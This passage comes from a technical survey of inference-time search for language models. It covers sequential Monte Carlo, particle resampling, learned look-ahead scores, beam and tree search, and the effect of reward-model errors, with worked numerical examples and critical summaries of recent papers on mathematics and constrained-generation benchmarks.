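Along a finished text, the intermediate scores cancel, just as exact values do, leaving only the finished text's score divided by the empty text's score. If the finished text's score is the exact weight exp(r/β), SMC approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, even when the intermediate scores are poor, provided that they never give zero to a text that could still succeed. The intermediate scores then affect only which particles survive and how many the search needs.

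McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use this freedom to steer a language tutor towards constructions such as "enjoy swimming". While the sentence is incomplete, a score that takes little compute rewards it for containing "enjoy". Once the sentence is finished, a parser checks that a verb ending in -ing depends on "enjoy", and only sentences that pass this check count as successes.

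Step scores change the answer if they also enter the final weight. This happens when a process reward model also scores the finished text, or when the program multiplies the scores from all steps. Suppose two texts both start with a score of 0.5 and finish at 0.9, but the first dips to 0.1 in between while the second stays at 0.5. With the ratios above, both end with a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the program multiplies the later scores instead, the weights are 0.09 and 0.45, so the temporary dip permanently makes the first text one-fifth as likely as the second.

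The particle filter in *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) resamples after every step with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the current score. These preferences accumulate, so the target is roughly the base probability times the exponential of the sum of all the step scores. The resampling probabilities also depend on the scale of the scores. A particle that scores 0.9 is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen in each draw as one that scores 0.5, but 9 times as likely if the program first converts both scores to log odds.

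### Four particles

Suppose four particles have equal weights and equal scores, and after the next step their scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their normalised weights are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The usual measure of how evenly the weights are spread is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here it is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. If the weights were 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, it would be about 1.2.

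The table shows what a round of resampling does in each case.

| Weights | Expected copies | Chance that each particle survives | Average number of different survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 34%, 59%, 76%, 87% | 2.6 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 3.6, 0.2, 0.12, 0.08 | >99%, 19%, 11%, 8% | 1.4 |

With the uneven weights, all four copies come from the same particle 66% of the time. This is a good use of computation if the particle's weight is justified, but if the particle contains a mistake, all four texts now contain that mistake.

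Resampling loses particles even when all of them have equal weight. With four such particles, only 2.7 different ones survive on average. Many programs therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as half or a third of N, and otherwise carry the weights forward. With either threshold, the program would resample the uneven set but not the more even one.

Systematic resampling reduces the unnecessary losses. It lays the weights end to end on a line of length 1 and picks the particles at four evenly spaced points, all shifted by the same random amount. Each particle then gets its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. Equally weighted particles all survive, and the average number of survivors for the more even set rises from 2.6 to 3.2. For the uneven set it stays at 1.4, because one particle holds most of the weight.

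### What determines the number of particles

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error of SMC when the base model makes the proposals and the reward of a finished text is exact. They measure the error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the target give to any event. It is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C_{\text{step}}\,(1+D)}{N}},$$

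where *H* is the number of steps, $C_{\text{step}}$ is the largest factor by which the target favours any single step over the base model, and *D* measures the error in the step scores, with 0 for perfect scores.

With ten steps, a factor of 2 and perfect scores, the bound requires 20,000 particles to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Experiments with language models typically use between 10 and 64, too few for the bound to guarantee anything. The bound is more useful as a guide to what makes the task hard. In tests where researchers could control the mismatch between the base model and the target, as well as the error in the scores, SMC's sampling error rose with both.

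SMC can need many particles even when the scores are exact. With one particle, resampling has no effect, so SMC returns a text from the base model. Golowich and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of particles must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps. Their variant avoids this by accepting or rejecting each proposed extension according to how much it raises the score, so one particle is enough when the scores are exact.

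Errors in the scores become more serious as texts get longer. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) studies the Bellman error, the mismatch between a partial text's score and the average score of its possible next steps. If this error shrinks in proportion to 1/T for texts of T steps, the computation SMC needs grows only polynomially with length. If the error is larger, the computation can grow exponentially for any method. For example, a 1% discrepancy at each of 100 steps can compound to a factor of 2.7, while a 10% discrepancy can compound to almost 14,000.

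### Learned look-ahead scores

A score based only on the text so far may be high for a polished opening that is unlikely to end well. Twisting replaces this score with a twist function, which estimates how well the text is likely to end. The ideal twist function is the value function, up to a constant factor that cancels when the weights are normalised. Statisticians already used twisted SMC when *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) brought it to language models, with a new way to learn the twist functions.

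Contrastive twist learning compares partial texts from the target distribution with partial texts that score highly under the current twist functions. Training raises the scores of the first group and lowers those of the second until the two groups match. Because samples from the target are hard to get, the method approximates them with weighted samples or with SMC itself.

Zhu and Lu describe several alternatives. One trains a classifier to tell whether a partial text came from the target or the base model. If an opening begins 6% of target texts and 2% of base-model texts, the ratio is 3. The ideal twist is proportional to this ratio, which can be calculated from the classifier's output. Another method predicts the final reward directly from the partial text, and a third trains each score to agree with the scores one step later.

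### Better proposals

In addition to improving the scores by twisting, a sampler can improve the extensions themselves with a better proposal. The best proposal multiplies the base model's probability of each next step by that step's value, as in the step-by-step sampling formula given earlier. If the values are exact, all the weights stay equal and resampling is unnecessary. But this proposal requires scoring every possible next step, which is practical only if scoring takes very little compute.

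A grammar checker takes little enough compute to run at every token, so Loula and colleagues let the model choose only among tokens that keep a program grammatical. They then multiply the partial text's weight by the total probability that the base model gave to those tokens. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.9 in one text and 0.01 in another, the first text's weight grows 90-fold relative to the second's. Without this correction, the sampler would treat the two texts alike, although the base model would almost never have continued the second one grammatically.

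Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show how much this kind of correction can matter. They looked for completions to which GPT-2 gave high probability after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two probabilities token by token, and rescaling at each token, gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The results had a correlation of only 0.09 with those from a direct prompt for someone who was both a physicist and an author. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions raised the correlation to 0.96.

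### Rewriting particles after resampling

After resampling, several particles may be identical. A rejuvenation move changes some of them without disturbing the target distribution. The standard choice is a Metropolis–Hastings step, which proposes an alternative for part of the text and accepts it with a probability that depends on both versions. If the base model writes the alternative ending *x′* for a partial text *x*, the acceptance probability is

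$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\hat V(x')}{\hat V(x)}\right).$$

The program always accepts an alternative with a higher score, and it accepts one with half the current version's score half of the time. Because it sometimes accepts a worse version, the move does not become a search for the highest score. Such moves usually rewrite only the latest part of a text, so they restore variety there but do not fix earlier mistakes that all the copies share.

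*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies rejuvenation only to low-reward duplicates. It uses two short continuations to estimate how each version will turn out, which avoids training a twist function but requires extra tokens. However, the resampling and rejuvenation steps have different target distributions, so the particles do not exactly follow either.

### Experiments on mathematics

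Puri and colleagues compared particle filtering with best-of-N and with DVTS, a version of beam search that runs several separate search trees. Every method generated 64 answers per problem and used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500.

| Base model | One answer | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
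| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The general-purpose Llama models gained most. With Llama-3.1-8B, particle filtering with 8 particles matched DVTS with a budget of 128. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, particle filtering also came first, but it solved only one or two more problems than DVTS. The budget counts generated answers and excludes the compute used for scoring, which is considerable when the reward model has seven times as many parameters as the generator. Best-of-64 scores each answer only once, while the particle filter scores every particle after every step.

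Golowich and colleagues ran each method 100 times on every MATH500 problem and compared the results for each problem. SMC with 32 particles did better than best-of-32 on most problems, so the average gain does not come from a few unusual ones.

### Experiments with constraints

Loula and colleagues tested SMC on tasks where programs could check partial outputs. One check ran unfinished Python code to see whether it crashed, and another tested whether the columns named in a database query existed in the right tables. The other tasks were writing a formal goal for a planning problem and designing drug-like molecules. The table compares SMC with ten particles to a version that writes ten texts in full and applies the same weights at the end. Entries are accuracies in percent, except for molecules, where they are drug-likeness scores out of 100.

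| Task | Base model | Weighting finished texts | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 6.3 | 25.7 | 41.9 |
| Molecules | 13.2 | 40.4 | 57.7 |
| Python for data science | 21.3 | 34.6 | 40.7 |
| Database queries | 53.1 | 61.8 | 62.0 |

The methods in the last two columns differ only in whether they resample, so this comparison isolates the effect of resampling better than most. Resampling helped on three tasks and made no difference on database queries. Even with 50 finished texts, the version without resampling scored only 39.3 on planning goals and 38.9 on molecules, lower than SMC scored with ten. The slower checks added between 0.3 and 31 milliseconds per token, usually on ordinary processors.

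Resampling needs an informative score. When Loula and colleagues removed the task-specific checks and kept only the grammar, resampling still raised accuracy on planning goals from 8.3% to 40.1% but did not help with molecules.

McCurdy and colleagues used SMC to raise a 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate at using a required construction from 58% to 98%. Without SMC, the model had as many attempts as SMC had particles, but the researchers chose among them by the model's own probabilities. Some of the gain may therefore come from the grammar check rather than from resampling, because they could also have used the check to pick a successful text from the finished attempts.

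### Reward-guided decoding with rejuvenation

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues combined SMC with look-ahead and rejuvenation, using 16 particles. For code, they compared the particles after every 64 tokens and rewarded those that passed unit tests. For mathematics, they used blocks of 512 tokens and a process reward model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval, while SMC without look-ahead or rejuvenation solved 78.7%, best-of-N 60.9% and the base model 32.9%. On MATH500, the figures were 79.0%, 71.0%, 65.0% and 49.8%, in the same order.

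Some of this gain comes from sharpening the base model towards its more probable tokens, which the method does in addition to using the reward. Sharpening alone raised accuracy on MATH500 to 62.8%. With DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA's science questions, sharpening alone scored 43.0%, slightly more than the full method's 42.4%.

The researchers also varied the number of samples or particles from 2 to 128 on 82 of the HumanEval problems. Best-of-N and plain SMC stopped improving at 73%, whereas the full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. But best-of-N ranked its programs by the base model's probability, while the SMC methods could run unit tests. A fairer baseline would sample programs using the same number of tokens and return one that passed the tests. The paper also does not say that the reward uses different tests from the final evaluation. If they are the same, the experiment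 measures how efficiently the search finds a passing program, but not how well it works with an unreliable reward.

### Does sampling withstand reward errors better?

Puri and colleagues argue that sampling is safer than maximising when the reward is imperfect. A maximiser searches for the highest-scoring text, so a single overrated text can decide the result. A sampler draws from all the texts that hold most of the target's probability, and an error in one text's reward affects only that text's share. In the earlier example with four outputs, a maximiser always returns the overrated D, whereas a sampler at beta = 1 returns it 29% of the time.

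At beta = 0.25, however, the sampler returns D 95% of the time. Sampling protects against a faulty reward only to the extent that it limits how strongly the reward counts. In practice, particle filters often end by choosing the highest-scoring candidate anyway. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward model in its experiments to guide the particles and to pick the final answer.

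The wins over best-of-N are weak evidence for the argument, because SMC also benefits from scoring unfinished texts. Beam search does too, so it is a better comparison. Puri and colleagues did not run plain beam search, but Giannone and colleagues did, with two base models on samples of 128 problems from four mathematics sets. Ordinary particle filtering won four of the eight comparisons, lost three and tied one, and several of the differences were only one or two problems. It won three of four comparisons on the harder AIME problems, with results averaged over budgets from 2 to 32 particles.

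If accurate sampling protects the search, more accurate sampling should give better answers, but the evidence for this is mixed. On Loula and colleagues' constrained tasks, the methods closest to the target distribution also tended to score highest. On mathematics, Golowich and colleagues found no such benefit from better step scores, and larger errors often went with higher accuracy. The results probably differ because the programmatic checks in the constrained tasks were close to what the user wanted. When a learned reward defines the target, more accurate sampling also reproduces the reward's mistakes more closely.

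SMC is most vulnerable to errors early in a text. Suppose 2 of 16 particles have started on the right approach. If all the scores are equal, one round of ordinary resampling removes both of them 12% of the time. If the reward model scores the wrong approach five times as high, it removes both 64% of the time. With 64 particles, 8 of them right, and the same five-to-one scores, the chance of losing all 8 is still 16%. With a fixed final target, a later high score can make up for the early low one, but only if at least one particle with the right approach survives.

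Giannone and colleagues found that this is a realistic danger. Their reward model overestimated partial solutions' chance of success and gave particles sharply different scores when it had little information to judge them by. Runs with a larger effective sample size solved more problems. The risk may be greater without a reward model. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) uses the language model's own uncertainty as the score and warns that a brief drop in uncertainty could make every particle follow a flawed line of reasoning.

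Giannone and colleagues propose entropic annealing as a remedy. It flattens the resampling probabilities in the first half of a run whenever the effective sample size (ESS) is at most half of N. At the very start, it raises each weight to the power ESS/N and normalises again. For example, the weights 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 become about 0.48, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.15, and the ESS rises from 1.2 to 3.1. Keeping the original target distribution would require weighting each copy by the ratio of its old weight to its flattened one. Otherwise, early scores have less influence on the final answer, which may help when those scores are unreliable.

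With Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, annealing raised average accuracy from 19.8% to 25.1%, compared with 16.2% for beam search and 15.8% for best-of-N. On AIME 2024 it made almost no difference, with 21.0% against 21.6%. Giannone and colleagues also tried extending every particle by one trial step before resampling and including that step's score in the weight. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.8% to 23.0%, but it required an extra generation step per particle. Both changes help when later scores are more reliable than early ones. If the reward model scores the wrong approach higher throughout, annealing only delays the loss of the right one.

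## Beam search and tree search over reasoning steps

Resampling is random, so a low-scoring partial text can survive a round. Beam search keeps only the highest-scoring partial texts. Tree search also stores the branches it passed over and can return to them. With language models, both methods usually work on whole reasoning steps, such as a line or paragraph of a solution, because a single token seldom contains enough to judge.

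### Three methods on one small tree

Suppose a model can start a problem in three ways, A, B and C, and finish each in two ways. Only B1 is correct. A process reward model gives these scores:

| First step | Score | One ending | Other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | A1: 0.40 | A2: 0.35 |
| B | 0.6 | B1: 0.90 (correct) | B2: 0.50 |
| C | 0.3 | C1: 0.25 | C2: 0.20 |

**Beam search** extends every partial solution it holds, scores the extensions and keeps the best few. The number it keeps is the beam width. With a width of 1, also called greedy search, it keeps A and ends with A1. With a width of 2, it keeps A and B, permanently drops C, compares the four endings of A and B, and returns B1.

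**Best-first search** keeps a list of the partial solutions it has not yet extended, and always extends the one with the highest score. It starts with A, whose endings score only 0.40 and 0.35. B now has the highest score on the list, so the search extends B next and stops at B1. Because the method compares scores at different depths, if scores tend to fall as solutions get longer, it keeps returning to short, promising openings and may use up its budget before it finishes anything.

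**Monte Carlo tree search** repeats four operations:

1. Select: move down the tree from the question, choosing branches that have a high average result or few visits.
2. Expand: add one or more new steps, drawn from the base model.
3. Roll out: let the base model complete the solution, and score the finished answer.
4. Back up: include that score in the average of every branch along the path.

A common selection rule picks the branch *i* with the highest value of

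$$\bar r_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the branch's average final score, $n_i$ is its number of visits, *n* is the number of visits to the fork, and *c* controls how much the search favours neglected branches. With *c* = 0.5, a branch with ten visits and an average of 0.60 gets 0.85. Its neighbour with two visits and an average of 0.50 gets 1.06, so the search tries the neighbour next.

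Suppose the first three rollouts in the small tree end in A1, B2 and C2. Each branch then has one visit, and B has the highest average, 0.50, so the fourth rollout goes through B. If it ends in B1, B's average rises to 0.70 and the search has found the correct answer.

The three methods depend on different scores. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives B a score of 0.2 instead of 0.6. Beam search with a width of 2 now keeps A and C and loses the correct answer. Best-first search extends A, finds that A1 outscores both B and C, and stops there. Monte Carlo tree search and best-of-N work as before because they use only the scores of finished solutions. Some versions of Monte Carlo tree search save compute by scoring the partial solution instead of rolling it out, which exposes them to the same error.

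### A test on 23 sets of mathematics problems

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared these methods with best-of-N on 23 benchmarks, from primary-school arithmetic to the AIME competition. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the scorer was Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter process reward model, described earlier.

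| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 by final score | 72.7 | 82 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9 | 210 |
| Greedy search, 6 continuations per step | 71.6 | 56 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4 | 82 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |

No tree search beat best-of-8. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse, but they generated about 2.6 and 11 times as many tokens. Best-first search did badly largely because it reached a final answer only 53% of the time. A variant that also took depth into account scored 48.1%. Its formula multiplies the score by the number of steps remaining, which favours shallower partial solutions, although the paper says the variant favours deeper ones.

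The averages make two of the methods look slightly worse than they are. Monte Carlo tree search scored 31.7% on MMLU-STEM, where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, its average would be 73.0%, against 72.6% for best-of-8. Greedy search was only 1.1 points less accurate than best-of-8 and used a third fewer tokens, so choosing step by step does not always use more tokens.

The base model produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 79.8% of problems, 7.1 points more than best-of-8. The reward model therefore missed many available correct answers. Searching harder for high step scores did not help. When greedy search sampled 20 continuations per step instead of 6, accuracy fell slightly, to 71.2%. An adaptive method that kept sampling continuations until the expected improvement in score no longer justified more sampling reached at most 71.4%.

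Cinquin and colleagues trace the problem to the scores of unfinished solutions. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the eventual answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline is unavoidable, because even an exact value function would predict the outcome less well when much of the solution is still unwritten. The correlations also pool different questions, so, like Iyengar's pooled figures, they can overstate how good the scorer is.

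The scorer was also less reliable on unfamiliar problems. The correlation between the last step's score and correctness was 0.71 on MATH, which supplied some of the scorer's training problems, but only 0.31 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

The study's main limitation is that it tested only one base model with one reward model. Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from other reward models with the same faults, but they did not test any. The base model was also so strong that best-of-8 scored at least 95% on six of the benchmarks, which left little room for any search method to improve the scores.

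### Lucky errors

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, call a partial solution viable if any continuation of it reaches the correct answer, however unlikely the base model is to write it. They treat a score as the true value plus a consistent bias and a random error. The top-scoring candidate tends to be one whose random error raised its score, an effect known as the winner's curse. When most candidates are not viable, the one whose score was raised most is usually not viable either.

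Suppose scoring errors are standard normal and one viable candidate has a true value 2 points above all its rivals. It scores below a single rival 8% of the time, below at least one of 7 rivals 29% of the time, and below at least one of 100 rivals 68% of the time. The risk grows because the expected largest error among the rivals rises with their number, from about 1.35 for 7 rivals to 2.5 for 100, which is more than the viable candidate's lead.

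For greedy search, Joo and Klabjan prove that the probability of picking a non-viable candidate is at least

$$\Phi(a)^{V}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(a+\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{U}\right]$$

for any number *a*. Here *V* and *U* are the numbers of viable and non-viable candidates, σ is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ(*a*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *a*. Γ is the largest lead, after bias, of any viable candidate over any non-viable one. The first factor is the probability that no viable candidate has an error above *a* standard deviations. The bracket is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate has an error large enough to overcome the lead as well.

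The bound rises with the noise and the number of non-viable candidates, and falls with the lead and the number of viable candidates. With the best choice of *a*, it gives 12% for the example with 7 rivals and 45% for the one with 100. The true figures are 29% and 68%, so the bound is loose but follows the same trend.

Mistakes accumulate with depth, because greedy search cannot go back. If the chance of a wrong choice is at least 5% at every step, at most about 60% of searches are still viable after 10 steps, and at most about 21% after 30. The paper's abstract describes lucky scores as becoming more likely with depth, but its theory assumes that the noise stays constant or shrinks as a solution gets longer. Only the chance that the search has made at least one mistake necessarily grows.

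A wider beam helps somewhat, because the search loses every viable candidate only if several non-viable ones outscore them all. In the example with 7 rivals, keeping two candidates instead of one cuts the loss rate from 29% to 13%.

These examples add nonviable candidates but keep only one viable one. In a real search, drawing more continuations also produces more viable ones. Suppose each continuation is viable with probability 0.1, and viable ones still score 2 points higher on average. The top-scoring candidate is then viable 44% of the time with 8 candidates and 92% of the time with 100. Independent errors can explain why step-level selection often fails when viable continuations are scarce, but not why drawing more continuations would make selection worse. Explaining that requires a different kind of error, such as a reward model that consistently overrates one type of wrong step.

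The same caution applies to an earlier analysis by Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. They assume exactly one correct candidate in a pool of any size, and estimate the largest useful pool as

$$1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where Δ is the correct candidate's lead. A lead of two standard deviations gives a pool of about 8, and a lead of three gives 91. Because of the assumption, the formula is more convincing as an illustration of how much the scorer's accuracy matters than as a limit on the number of candidates.

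Their experiments support that reading. They ran beam search with widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the width rose from 1 to 4.

| Base model | Scored by process reward model | Scored by the base model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.4 | +0.1 |
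| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.2 | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +8.9 | −3.9 |

The algorithm and base models were the same in both columns, so the difference came from the scorer. However, the comparison is with a single sampled solution, so it does not show that beam search beats best-of-N.

Dalal and colleagues also suggest measuring the gap between the two highest scores whenever the search makes a choice, which requires no labels. In biology questions scored by the base model's confidence, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of choices. Frequent small gaps may mean that the choices are almost random, although two equally good candidates also produce a small gap. A more direct test is to compare widths of 1 and 2 on a small labelled set.

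Wider beams do not necessarily help larger reasoning models either. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply once the beam size exceeded two. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B gained nothing or got worse.

### Keeping dissimilar partial solutions

If a reward model overrates one type of wrong step, the highest-scoring partial solutions may all contain it. Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, keeps a group of partial solutions that score well but differ from one another. It chooses the group *S*, of a fixed size, that maximises

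$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S}K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is a partial solution's score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two partial solutions, between 0 and 1. The program calculates similarity from the reward model's internal representations of the texts. *B* controls how cautious the rule is. If similar partial solutions have similar errors, the penalty is the most by which the reward model could have overrated the whole group, given a limit *B* on the size of the error pattern. The rule therefore maximises the group's minimum possible true value, which gives the method its name.

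Suppose three partial solutions score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, and the search can keep two. The first two are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.95, while the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each. With *B* = 0.3, the near-duplicates together get 1.58 − 0.59 = 0.99. The first and third get 1.50 − 0.44 = 1.06, so the search keeps those two. If the reward model has overrated the approach shared by the near-duplicates, the search still has a different approach to pursue.

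Joo and Klabjan tested the rule on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems, with two small base models and budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. Maximin search had the best result in 14 of these 16 settings, including four ties, and never did worse than best-of-N. Ordinary beam search, guided by the same reward model, beat best-of-N in five settings, lost to it in nine and tied in two.

The clearest gain was on MATH-500 with Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64 solutions, where maximin search reached 70.2%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary beam search and 65.8% for best-of-N. With a budget of 16, the extra selection added less than 0.3% to the running time. These budgets exclude the computation needed to score the solutions after every step.

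Some figures in the paper's text conflict with its results table. The text reports that maximin search raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 6.7% to 13.3% with Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64, but the table shows a rise from 7.8% to 8.9%. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a budget of 16, the text gives ordinary beam search 10.0% and a variant of best-of-N 13.3%, while the table gives 8.9% and 14.4%. The paper also reports an average relative improvement over ordinary beam search of 17% to 35%, but the table implies about 3% to 28%, depending on the base model and budget. The largest averages come from gains on AIME, where solving two or three more of the 30 problems can nearly double the score.

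In a separate test on 100 MATH problems, Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the step scores. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced accuracy by 12.7% for ordinary beam search and 1.4% for maximin search, relative to each method's accuracy without noise. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%.

It is unclear how accurate the two methods were in this test without added noise. The paper reports 76% for ordinary beam search in one place and 71% in another, and 79% for maximin search. But the percentage losses correspond to whole numbers of problems only if ordinary beam search started at 71% and maximin search at 74%. In that case, under the stronger noise, ordinary beam search solved 12 fewer problems and maximin search solved 4 fewer.

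The noise was also independent for each partial solution, whereas the theory behind the rule concerns errors shared by similar solutions. The test is therefore evidence that diversity makes a search more robust in general, but it does not check the theory. Accuracy also depended on how similarity was measured, falling from 79% to 74% with a different way of calculating distances between the same representations.

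### Where step-level search does better

Some results for step-level search are positive. An early comparison, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tested a PaLM 2 model on MATH with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse at the largest budgets.

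Lookahead search continued each candidate for up to three more steps before scoring it, and generally did worst for the same budget. Snell and colleagues consider it representative of how Monte Carlo tree search would work with a trained reward model. They blame over-optimisation for the decline at large budgets. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

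The results also depended on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five levels according to how often the base model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

On easy problems, several independent solutions are likely to be correct, so guidance is hardly needed. A stronger search mainly finds more of the reward model's errors. On moderately hard problems, correct solutions are rare, and guidance can direct more of the budget towards them. On the hardest problems, there may be no viable partial solution to keep.

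Snell and colleagues chose the search method according to each problem's difficulty and roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the generation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 solutions to each problem and did not count that computation. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also recommends beam search for hard questions and small compute budgets. It advises using Monte Carlo tree search only with a reward model that is at least 90% accurate.

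Cinquin and colleagues' detailed results partly fit this pattern. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, best-of-8 solved 5, Monte Carlo tree search 8 and beam search 9. On AIME 2025, they solved 4, 7 and 5, respectively. These differences amount to a few problems and did not carry over to OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, where best-of-8 did slightly better than both.

The base model also matters. In Puri and colleagues' experiments, DVTS beat best-of-64 by much more with the general-purpose Llama models than with the Qwen models trained for mathematics. Cinquin and colleagues used a Qwen mathematics model, which may be one reason they found no gain.

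The scorer must also suit the base model. Snell and colleagues first trained a process reward model on PRM800K, the human-labelled set, and found that even best-of-N easily exploited its errors. They suspect this happened because GPT-4, rather than their own model, had written the solutions in that set. They then trained a new scorer on labels from their own model's rollouts and used it for all their search results. Poor results with a ready-made reward model may therefore be due more to a mismatch with the base model than to the search method.

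*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer beam search for long outputs. As in the earlier 20-step example, selecting at every step can avoid an exponential rise in the number of attempts. The paper's version of beam search ranks partial texts by the base model's own probability, estimated from samples, and uses the reward only to choose among finished texts.

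The guarantee assumes that, at every length, the beginning of the best answer is more probable than any other text. Under this strong assumption, always taking the most probable token would already produce the best answer. The theory therefore does not cover problems on which the base model prefers a wrong approach. Without the assumption, He et al. construct a case in which a beam of width 1 loses the best answer at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws.

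Other favourable results do not isolate the effect of scoring steps. According to *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with step-level search was about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter one on three sets of mathematics problems. But Cobbe and colleagues had closed a larger gap in model size by scoring only finished solutions. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that ReST-MCTS, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, outperformed best-of-N. ReST-MCTS also trains the base model and the reward model on the results of its searches, so some of the gain may come from training.

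Agents that use software tools have another reason to check each step, because one wrong action can make later ones fail. In an example from Li and colleagues' benchmark for such agents, a user asks to have some files put in a backup folder, but the copy command works only on files in the current folder. The correct action changes the current folder first, while the wrong one passes full file paths to the command. In the best-of-8 tests described earlier, scorers that recognised correct actions more accurately also produced larger gains.

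## Backtracking when step scores are wrong

Beam search and particle resampling guard against wrong step scores by keeping several partial texts, but they cannot undo a mistake that all the surviving texts share. Alternatively, the program can erase recent steps and try again. Rohatgi and colleagues show how to do this without distorting the distribution of finished texts, even when the step scores are wrong.

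### How small errors build up

In the paper's first example, a base model writes a text of fixed length, choosing each letter from *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability. Any text that contains *c* is worthless, and all others are equally good, so the target is a random string of *a*'s and *b*'s. The true value of a partial text is its chance of reaching the end without a *c*. The scorer gets these values right, except that it overrates every text whose last letter is *a* by a factor of 1 + ε.

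The step-by-step sampler described earlier multiplies the base probability of each possible next letter by that letter's score. It never writes c, but it writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). For ε = 0.1 this is 0.524 instead of 0.5, a small difference.

| Length | Expected a's in target | Expected a's from sampler | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
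| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to the text's length, while the standard deviation of the count grows only with the square root of the length. The surplus is about half a standard deviation at length 100 and nearly five at length 10,000, where the sampler's texts hardly overlap with the target's.

When the scores are exact, the intermediate ones cancel because each equals the average score of the possible next steps. Here, the current text's score is 10% too high if it ends in a and correct if it ends in b, but the average score one letter later is always 5% too high. Each a therefore makes the text about 5% more likely than it should be, and each b about 5% less likely.

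Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not build up in this way if every score equals the average of the scores one step later, even when the scores are wrong. Scores calculated by comparing the probabilities of two language models have this property automatically, but scores from a model trained on rollouts usually do not.

### A score that arrives one step late

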